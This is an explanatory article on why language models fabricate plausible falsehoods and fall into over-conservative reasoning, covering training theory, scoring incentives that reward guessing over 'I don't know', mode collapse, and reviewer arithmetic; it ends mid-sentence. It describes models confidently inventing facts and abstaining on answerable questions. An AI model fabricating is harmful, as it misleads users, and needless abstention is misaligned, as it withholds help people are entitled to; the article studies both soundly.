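# Fabrication and Over-Conservative Reasoning in Single Language Models, and What a Second Model Can Correct

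## The two failures and the ways of checking for them

People often accept a single large language model's answer without checking it, but the answer can go wrong in two ways. The model may fabricate, stating a falsehood that no test of logic or consistency exposes. Or it may reason too conservatively, keeping to a familiar approach and missing a correct but unusual solution. A second model can review the answer, but how much it can correct depends on where the mistake arose and what the second model has to check the answer against.

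### How a model arrives at an answer

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the sentences in that text as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

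Post-training turns this predictor into something that answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the main methods. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward the model when an automatic test finds its answer correct. This is correctness-rewarded training, which most papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, called it the major new training stage of 2025 and credited it with teaching models to split problems into intermediate calculations.

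A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score z for every token v in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user chooses. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version, in which T equals 1. Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0. The top token has a probability of about 67 percent at T = 1, 87 percent at T = 0.5 and 51 percent at T = 2, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same question can therefore end in different answers, and each run is one sample.

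Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and gave a reason for every line, including the claim that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A model with a chain of thought compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. But the chain is still sampled text, like the rest of the output. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) stress in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the steps before it are sound.

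### A valid argument from an invented fact

A hallucination, or fabrication, is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some papers also use the word for nonsensical steps, while others use it only for statements that the source text does not support. The causes are largely statistical, since arbitrary facts follow no pattern that a model could learn and most tests score a lucky guess higher than an admission of ignorance.

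Consider a hypothetical argument in three steps:

1. Adam Kalai completed a dissertation, "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning," at Harvard in 2005.
2. The paper under discussion appeared in 2003.
3. So Kalai published the paper two years before completing the dissertation.

The third step follows from the other two, and its subtraction is right, but the first step is invented. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and a DeepSeek model supplied this title, university and year. The real dissertation dates from 2001, so the paper in the example came out two years after it. The other two models gave different titles and years, also wrong, and all three replies look like library catalog entries.

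An analytical check is a test of form, internal consistency or step-by-step validity that uses only the text and the checker's own knowledge. Lee and Hockenmaier sort such tests into four categories, and applying them to the argument shows what analytical checks can miss. A step is valid if it follows from earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them, and step 3 passes. A step is coherent if the text has already introduced everything it relies on, and step 3 passes again because both dates are there. A step is grounded if it agrees with the question and any documents that came with it. If the question mentioned no date, there is nothing for the invented date to contradict. The last category, utility, is whether a step helps reach the correct answer, which a checker without that answer can only estimate.

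The same falsehood can be easy or impossible to catch, depending on the text around it. Lee and Hockenmaier use the example of the false statement that Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If earlier steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is invalid. Without either, nothing in the text contradicts it. Kalai and colleagues make a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. The dissertation error is extrinsic, while a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is intrinsic, which a checker can find from the word alone.

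An analytical check can still work in two ways. If the checker learned the right year in its own training, it can object to step 1. Or someone can ask the model again and compare the answers. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates when asked repeatedly for Kalai's birthday. Inconsistent answers like these are a warning sign, but asking again won't reveal the error if the model gives the same wrong date every time.

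An external check brings in new information, such as a search result, a program run or the output of a formal proof checker. Looking up the dissertation in a catalog would settle the question in seconds. External checks also have limits. A program run that confirms the subtraction in step 3 does not check step 1. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but those may not be the assumptions the user had in mind.

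### A routine solution and an unusual one

Conservative reasoning is a model's tendency to keep to familiar approaches, or to drop or withhold unusual ones, when an unusual one would have been right. Han, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, discuss a puzzle that can be approached in either a familiar or an unusual way. The solver must find a six-digit number from several clues. One long-winded clue describes six versions of the number: the original, the four made by rotating it one or two places left or right, and the one made by swapping its halves. According to the clue, the first and last digits of the six versions' sum match the last two digits of the original number, in some order.

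The routine approach is to take a candidate, say 416723, and do the addition:

416723 + 167234 + 672341 + 723416 + 234167 + 341672 = 2,555,553

The candidate passes because it ends in 23 and the sum begins with 2 and ends with 3. Checking any other candidate requires a separate addition.

The short approach uses the fact that each digit appears exactly once in every column across the six versions. Every column therefore adds up to the digit sum, here 4 + 1 + 6 + 7 + 2 + 3 = 23, and the total is 23 × 111,111 = 2,555,553. A second clue is that the digit sum equals the number formed by the last two digits. If those digits are X and Y, the total is 111,111 × (10X + Y). Its last digit is Y, and its first digit is X as long as X + Y is less than 10, because then no column carries. So the long-winded clue amounts to "X + Y is less than 10," which a solver can apply at the start.

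In the solution that Han and colleagues reprint, OpenAI's o3 model saved this clue for last and added up the rotations by hand. Every step is correct, so a reviewer who checks steps would find nothing to object to. Missing the insight only added work here, because there were just six digits, but in a search too large to work through, the model would also fail to find the answer.

A model can be "conservative" in several ways that need not occur together. One is using few approaches. Many problems have several correct answers, or several correct routes to one answer, and each is called a solution mode. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graph-coloring problem, where linked points must get different colors, with six valid colorings. A model that returns the same valid coloring in every sample is never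 wrong, and training that rewards correctness does not penalize the repetition. The habit does harm when the model's usual approach doesn't work on a new problem.

Abandoning a promising line of reasoning is a separate problem, which Wang and colleagues named "underthinking" in January 2025. In their example, a model correctly reads two equations as ellipses, which would have led to the answer. It then drops the idea, tries about two dozen others, and ends on a guess that none of them supports. Changing course is often right, however. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes a switch as premature if the model could still have reached a correct solution from the point where it left, and as justified if a contradiction had already ruled the line out. A model that switches this much doesn't lack approaches, so fixing one habit may worsen another. A penalty on switching would keep the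 model on its first bad idea as well as its first good one.

The other failure is abstaining, or declining to answer, when the model could have answered. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behavior, abstentions include "I don't know," other expressions of high uncertainty, and replies that point out a flaw in the question. Abstaining is the right response when a question has no answer or the model has no basis for one. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that models also abstain on questions they could have answered, and that the wording of the prompt can cause this.

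Of the conservative habits, abstention comes closest to being the opposite of fabrication, since a model that always replies "I don't know" never fabricates anything and is also useless. The other habits are less clearly its opposite. The model with the ellipses, for example, dropped a good idea and then gave an unsupported answer, which comes close to showing both failures in one reply. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) interprets earlier work as showing that creativity and hallucination are "neither identical nor independent." It also found a trade-off between them inside two small models, but it studied creativity in story writing, which is quite different from finding an unusual proof. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) reports that methods for reducing hallucination differ in their effect on creativity.

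### What a reviewer can get wrong

A reviewer is a model that judges an answer; papers also call it a verifier, a judge or a critic. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, a reviewer usually passes or fails the whole chain of reasoning, points to the first wrong step, or judges a single step given the steps before it. Whatever the form, a verdict on a finished answer has four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
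|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance: a sound answer goes through | False rejection: the danger for an unusual but correct solution |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance: the danger with a well-formed fabrication | Correct rejection: the check exposes the fabrication |

Li and colleagues also use "false rejection," but for a step inside one model's chain of thought, where the model discards a workable hypothesis for a false reason. This is closely related to false rejection at review, since both discard a good idea, but here the idea is lost before anyone else can read it.

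Conservative reasoning fits the table only in part. The reviewer can accept or reject an unusual correct solution only if the first model writes it down. If the model gives a routine answer instead, the reviewer may judge that answer correctly, but the unusual solution will still be missing. An abstention does not fit the table at all, because it contains no answer that could be right or wrong.

A single accuracy figure can hide which error a reviewer makes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A reviewer that accepts everything is correct 80 times but stops no fabrication. A stricter reviewer that rejects all 20 wrong answers, plus 10 right ones that look odd, is correct 90 times. Its accuracy is higher, but the 10 right answers it rejected may be the unusual solutions the user most needed.

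### Four arrangements

In a self-check, the model that wrote the answer also judges it, either in the same conversation or in a new one containing only the question and the answer. A fresh look can catch a subtraction error. But the model's weights are the same, so a gap in what it learned about Kalai's dissertation remains.

A different model used as a reviewer may have learned things the first model did not. It helps less when the two models' errors are correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Models trained on much the same text may have the same gaps in knowledge, and a reviewer that also tends to use routine methods may reject the same unusual ones.

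Voting takes the most frequent answer among independent samples from one or more models. A program counts the answers without judging the reasoning, so they must be easy to compare, as dates and numbers are. If three samples give three different birthdays, no answer wins, and the disagreement is useful information. But voting rejects rare answers even when they are correct. If one sample in ten finds the insight that solves a problem and the other nine agree on a routine wrong answer, voting picks the wrong answer.

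In a debate, models read one another's answers over several rounds and may revise their own. If only one of the ten samples has the insight, the other nine can now take its argument into account, and a good argument might change their answers. But a fluent fabrication can also spread to models that had the right answer, and once models have read each other's answers, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. Any of the four arrangements can include an external check. Without one, the models can check an invented fact only against what they have already learned.

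## What theory says about how training produces each failure

The rewards at each stage of training shape what a model knows and which solutions it tends to produce. Several groups have mathematically derived the effects of these rewards in simplified settings. The results on fabrication come mostly from one line of work, while those on narrowing, the loss of all but a few solution modes, come from accounts that partly disagree.

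### Why good prediction produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare writing a true statement with recognizing one. (The paper is the *Nature* version of the preprint with the dissertation example.) They divide all the plausible texts a model might write into a set V of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. A classifier must then judge whether each text in a mixture is valid. Half of the mixture consists of valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training data, and the other half consists of errors picked uniformly at random.

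Any language model can do this job. Compute the probability that the model gives to the text, and label the text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then links the model's performance as a classifier to its performance as a writer:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that consists of errors.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the model mislabels when it acts as the "is it valid?" classifier. Coin-flipping gives 1/2.
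- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when each right answer has many wrong alternatives, as a birthday does.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the training text that the model places above the 1/|E| line and the share of its own output that lies above that line.

The proof considers two kinds of classifier mistake. The first is accepting an erroneous text because the model gives it a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The second is rejecting valid texts because their probabilities fall below the threshold. If these texts make up a share b of the training data, they add b/2 to the classifier's error rate. When δ is small, about the same share b of the model's own output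 also falls below the threshold. At most |V| valid texts can be in that output, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for very little of it and the rest must be errors.

The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. If the model never answers "I don't know" and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error and is wrong only about the true one, which gives err_iiv = 1/2. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 percent.

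Calibration is the most important assumption. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because such a model has a large δ, since all its output lies above the line and much of the training text does not. So the theorem allows a language model that never fabricates, but only if the model does not match its training data in this sense.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training should make δ small. If a model's output falls above the line more often than the training text does, scaling down all the above-the-line probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and pre-training optimizes for such improvements. δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, so it is zero at a minimum of the loss, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This is a weak form of calibration, since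 even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it. The argument applies to a model fresh from pre-training. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that has since learned to abstain should be poorly calibrated, and the bound no longer constrains such a model much.

### Facts that the training data state once

The theorem implies a higher error rate when the classification is harder. Correct spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" almost every time, and the bound is close to zero. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them does not help with the next one.

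For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The paper's example is a training set in which 20 percent of the birthday facts appear once, so that a pre-trained model should fabricate at least about 20 percent of birthdays. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two correction terms come to about half a percentage point each, so the exact bound for a calibrated model is about 19 percent. The paper also proves that some calibrated model achieves an error rate of about 20 percent, so there is little room to improve the bound.

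A model could memorize every fact in its training data and still make these errors, because the errors concern facts it never saw. The number of singletons, facts that appear only once in training, gives an estimate of how common those unseen facts are. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if a training set contains many singletons, users will probably ask about many facts it leaves out.

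The idealized setting assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each question is as common among users as in the training data. Each fact has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way. That answer is equally likely to be any of the candidates and is independent of every other fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more fabrication where the data contain errors or a fact has several wordings. The independence assumption could instead make the theory overestimate fabrication, since real facts usually follow patterns. For instance, a first name can suggest a decade of birth, which gives a model a better chance than pure guessing.

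*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived a similar bound for a setting without prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) shows that the basic form of this bound has an error term that grows with the training corpus, so the bound becomes empty when the corpus is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoided this by adding an assumption about how regularly probability is spread. They also relaxed the assumption that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, letting the likelihoods differ by a fixed factor. The 2026 theorem has a corpus-size term that shrinks as N grows, but it relies on the uniformly random answers just described. *Innovation* also distinguishes the claim that calibrated models fabricate at all from the much stronger claim that they do so at a rate close to the share of facts they have not seen, which needs the stronger assumptions.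 Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship between fabrication, singletons and calibration.

One-off facts do not explain every fabrication. Models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though most real references appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their extreme example is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He," a trigram model uses only the words "out of," so it makes the same prediction for both, although one should end with "her mind" and the other with "his mind." If both sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however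 much data it is trained on. Current models have a similar problem with counting letters, because they process tokens and have no direct access to the letters.

These differences in difficulty explain why fabrications look sound. Sentences that give a dissertation's title, university and year appear many times in the training data, but the facts about a particular dissertation may appear once or not at all. The model therefore learns the form almost perfectly and has to guess the facts. Grammar, tone and citation layout are also the easiest features for a reader or an analytical check to inspect, so pre-training removes most of the errors that such a check would find but leaves many that it would miss.

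The theorems already assume clean training data and allow for abstentions, so they still apply after the data is cleaned and examples of "I don't know" are added. Giving the model a search tool or making it larger does reduce errors, but according to Kalai and colleagues, some questions will stay unanswerable, such as one about an unlisted birthday, and the model needs an incentive to decline them.

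### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, and several methods do reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models undermines these methods. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is a birthday picked at random.

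Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. On the other 50, the first model guesses and is right 10 percent of the time, while the second abstains. The first model gets 55 right and the second gets 50, so anyone who chooses between them by accuracy will pick the first, even though it also gives 45 false answers.

Subtracting L points for a wrong answer changes the calculation. Answering now earns

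p − (1 − p) × L

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is the threshold t. A penalty of 1 means that the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 percent and a penalty of 9 to 90 percent. In the example, a penalty of 1 gives the guessing model 55 − 45 = 10 points and leaves the cautious one with 50. Awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for an error has the same effect, because the scores differ only by a shift and a rescaling.

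The formula also shows how a test can make a model too cautious. If the penalty is 9, a model that is 85 percent sure should abstain, but a student who wants a best guess would rather have the answer. Because no single penalty suits every user, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics," test questions that state the penalty, so that a model can guess when it is low and abstain when it is high. In their experiment on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, stating the penalty removed the conflict between making fewer errors and scoring well.

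Right-or-wrong scoring is common. Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's instructions, "I don't know" can score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6. The link from test scores to a model's behavior is an argument about incentives, which the theorems do not cover. Developers can choose to accept lower accuracy, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstains often even though this lowers its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want the model to be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to everyday use.

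### Why equal rewards favor one solution

The same arithmetic applies to training that rewards correct answers if an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. Such training also affects which correct answers a model gives.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model earns the maximum reward whenever all its answers are correct, whether it always gives the same one or spreads its answers evenly over the correct ones. The concentration arises during training, because the model learns from its own samples.

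Suppose a model solves a problem by route A with probability 0.5 and by route B with probability 0.2, both correct, and gives a wrong answer with probability 0.3. As with single tokens, treat the probabilities as coming from scores through the softmax formula. The average reward is 0.7. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the score of each answer changes, per unit step, by

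probability × (reward − average reward)

For route A this is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for route B it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and for the wrong answers it is 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21. Both routes earn the same reward, but A's score rises two and a half times as much. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of e^(0.15 − 0.06), from 2.5 to about 2.74. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Unit steps | Route A | Route B | Wrong answers | Ratio of A to B |
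|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 56.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 2.74 |
| 5 | 70.0% | 19.2% | 10.8% | 3.65 |
| 10 | 77.2% | 16.8% | 5.9% | 4.59 |

The probability of Route B rises slightly at first, as both routes gain probability from the wrong answers. It then falls below its starting point, even though Route B earned the full reward every time the model used it. Meanwhile, accuracy rises from 70 to 94 percent, so a developer who watches only accuracy would see nothing wrong.

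*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gives the general equation. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a rate of p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j, where p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the average. With equal rewards, whichever answer leads extends its lead. The paper describes this growth as exponential, which requires the difference between the two terms to stay roughly constant. When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, however, a shrinks as the model improves, so the growth in the table slows without stopping.

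*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* derived a similar result for a model that mixes several fixed strategies. Among equally good strategies, training promotes the initially more common ones faster. d'Aliberti and colleagues extend the analysis to solution modes. If one correct mode starts ahead of all the others, its share of the correct answers approaches 100 percent, a "winner takes all" outcome.

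Real training estimates the gradient from small batches of samples instead of computing it exactly. In GRPO, a common algorithm for correctness-rewarded training, the model writes K answers to a question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the batch average. Lochab and colleagues describe a cycle in which a popular answer appears more often in the batch, contributes more to the update, and so appears still more often in the next batch. Eventually a rare answer stops appearing in the samples, and training can't reinforce an answer it doesn't sample. With 16 samples per batch, an answer with a probability of 20 percent appears in 97 percent of batches, but one with a probability of 0.1 percent appears in only 1.6 percent. Lochab and colleagues tested the cycle in a toy system with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability. When the outputs started equally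 likely, chance in the sampling put one ahead, and the system collapsed onto it.

Learning from fixed examples has a different effect. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) compares the two methods for a pair of equally good answers. In the example above, if training instead imitates one written example of A and one of B, the first step leaves A's score unchanged and raises B's by 0.6, which brings their scores closer together. The leading answer's advantage therefore depends on weighting each answer by how often the model already produces it.

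In all this mathematics, each answer has its own independent score. As d'Aliberti and colleagues note, it leaves out shared weights, the details of the optimizer, and any penalty for moving away from the original model. Shared weights could matter a great deal, because two routes to a proof may use the same lemma, and training on one could then strengthen the other.

*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) argues that concentrating probability on good answers makes a model more reliable when it has only a few attempts, and that the harm begins when almost no probability remains on other answers. Lochab and colleagues explain the harm by supposing that some correct answers stop working and nobody knows in advance which. In the worst case, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers keeps the most probability on those that still work. A model that has collapsed onto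 one answer keeps none if that answer fails.

### What a penalty for change does

Developers often add a penalty that holds the trained model close to the base model it started from. The penalty is usually a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known formula for the best possible model under such a penalty:

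π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, R(y) is the reward, and ∝ means "proportional to." Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

If both routes earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 2.5. With β = 0.5, for example, the best model uses route A 67.5 percent of the time and route B 27 percent, and is wrong 5.5 percent of the time. Changing β affects the share of wrong answers but not the ratio of A to B.

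GX-Chen and colleagues say this training is "designed" to collapse for two reasons. First, it preserves the base model's imbalance between solutions that earn the same reward. A full solution runs to hundreds of tokens, and its probability is the product of hundreds of factors, so two solutions can differ in probability by orders of magnitude before training begins. Weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. Second, training greatly amplifies the effect of small differences in reward. If solution A earns 1.00 and solution B earns 0.99, a β of 0.001 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^10, or about 22,000.

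*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), however, uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse. The disagreement is over what "collapse" means. The proof shows that every answer with a nonzero probability under the base model keeps a nonzero probability. But a solution that appears once in a million samples meets that condition and is still of no practical use.

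### Whether the leader wins by advantage or by luck

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, set out a framework called Distributional Creative Reasoning, which covers several training methods with one equation and predicts a different outcome for each:

- STaR samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Here the leader takes over. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio of A to B grows at a rate of (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.43.
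- GRPO leaves the ratio of A to B where it was, on average. Nothing protects it, however, so random variation between batches can gradually push it to an extreme.
- DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, draws the probabilities of the preferred answers together.

The prediction for GRPO contradicts the work of Sinha and of Lochab and their colleagues, apparently because the two sides model a training step differently. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equation, the *probability* of a correct answer grows at a rate of p × a, so routes A and B grow by the same percentage and their ratio doesn't change. In the softmax calculation, the answer's *score* grows at that rate. Converting scores into probabilities brings in p a second time, which gives the more common answer its advantage. Real training adjusts billions of shared weights and matches neither equation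 exactly.

Under both accounts, a model can end up with one solution, but they differ on which solution and how fast. If the most common solution has a built-in advantage, it should nearly always take over, and larger batches should not preserve the others. If the cause is random drift, as when a gene spreads through a small population, a less common solution sometimes takes over, and larger batches slow the process.

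### Human raters and typical text

Human raters may prefer some correct answers to others, whereas the accounts so far assume that the reward treats them alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar text, and that training a model on their preferences makes it share this one. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters with these tendencies could undervalue an unusual solution and might also trust a fluent fabrication.

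The argument begins with a model of the raters' reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

The first term is how good the answer really is. The second is a bonus for being typical, measured by the probability the base model gives the text, and α is the strength of this bias. The full version also has a noise term. To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness score, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ±0.07.

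Putting this reward into the formula for training with a KL penalty gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If routes A and B are equally good, the ratio of their probabilities becomes 2.5^γ. When α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio rises to 6.25. When α is five times β, γ is 6 and the ratio rises to 244. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but training makes it permanent. The strength of the effect in practice is less certain than its direction, because the estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The estimates therefore do not give γ directly.

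More data would not remove the bias, because the raters do have this preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer can preserve the bias. The same paper found that ordinary fine-tuning on examples can make a model's output less varied or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the dataset.

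### How the explanations fit together

For two equally correct routes that start at a ratio of 2.5, the accounts predict different outcomes and lead to different remedies.

| Account | Ratio of A to B after training | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Keeps growing | Divide each reward by how often the answer occurs |
| Lochab and colleagues | Grows until B drops out of the samples | Penalize uneven probabilities among correct answers |
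| GX-Chen and colleagues | Stays at 2.5 | Pay more for good answers that the base model rarely gives |
| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, for GRPO | Stays at 2.5 on average, but drifts | Reward variety and count similar solutions as near-duplicates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Becomes 2.5^γ | Ask the model for several answers with their probabilities |

Some of these conflicts arise because the researchers studied different questions. Sinha and colleagues follow training step by step without a penalty for change, while GX-Chen and colleagues calculate where training with the penalty would end. If the penalty is weak, a run that stops early could still be moving toward a single winner. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's result that DPO evens out probabilities depends on the assumption that raters treat correct answers as equals, which Zhang and colleagues dispute.

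Other differences between the accounts are real. Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, but Lochab and colleagues prove that an evenly spread model reaches that goal just as well. Collapse is therefore one possible result of maximizing average reward, and the training method makes it likely. The typicality account depends on human raters, so it cannot explain narrowing when only a program checks the answers. Typicality could still contribute if the model went through preference training first, because that would give the typical route a larger initial lead.

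The accounts also differ on how much a second model should help. If narrowing magnifies an imbalance already in the base model, or a preference that most raters share, then two models trained on similar text and ratings should settle on the same familiar solution, and the second would rarely supply the one the first is missing. If chance determines which solution training favors, the two models should often settle on different ones. In tests by d'Aliberti and colleagues, mixing the answers of two models covered more solution modes than the two models did alone, on average, which suggests that models do not all end up favoring the same solution.

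## What theory says a second opinion can add

A second model can judge the first model's answers or supply its own. Judging helps only if the second model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the benefit can then be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The gain from a reviewer

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. A reviewer accepts right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, so b is its rate of false acceptance and 1 − a its rate of false rejection. Of all the answers, a share pa is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

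pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract p from this figure and call the difference the verifier gain. For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, four reviewers would do as follows:

| a | b | Share of answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 70% | none |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 78% | 81% | 11 points |
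| 0.9 | 0.2 | 69% | 91% | 21 points |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 38% | 92% | 22 points |

When a equals b, the reviewer's verdict is unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and the gain is zero. The reviewer in the last row judges only 62 percent of answers correctly, against 87 percent for the one above it, yet its gain is slightly larger. This is because the gain covers only the answers a reviewer accepts, so it leaves out the half of the correct answers that this reviewer rejects.

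Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, expresses the same result as odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the odds rise from 2.3 to 10.5. If a second reviewer has the same rates and makes its mistakes independently, its acceptance raises the odds to 47, a probability of about 98 percent. But Aksu also proves that reviewers working from the same evidence cannot together do better than the best decision that evidence allows. For example, ten reviewers could all confirm the subtraction in the argument about Kalai's dissertation without adding any evidence about the year.

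A reviewer that only rejects answers fixes nothing. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the share of questions that end in a right answer falls from 70 to 63 percent, because the user gets no answer to the rest. The usual remedy is to draw new samples until the reviewer accepts one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending with a right answer after at most N samples:

(pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pa + (1 − p)b

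This gives 63, 83 and 89 percent for one, two and three samples, and never more than 91 percent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already pointed out this ceiling, which more computing cannot raise because every new sample brings a new chance of false acceptance. False rejections only require extra samples, unless the reviewer rejects every correct solution to a question. The paper leaves open whether that happens in practice.

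The numbers above apply when all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 5 percent on the other half. After three rejections, 99 percent of the questions still open are hard, and only 22 percent of the answers the reviewer then accepts are right. If a wrong answer does harm, it is better to stop early. In programming tests with a penalty for wrong code, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below 10.

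### Models that share their mistakes

If two models each err 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9 percent of questions. A correlation of r between the errors adds r × 0.3 × 0.7, so the share becomes

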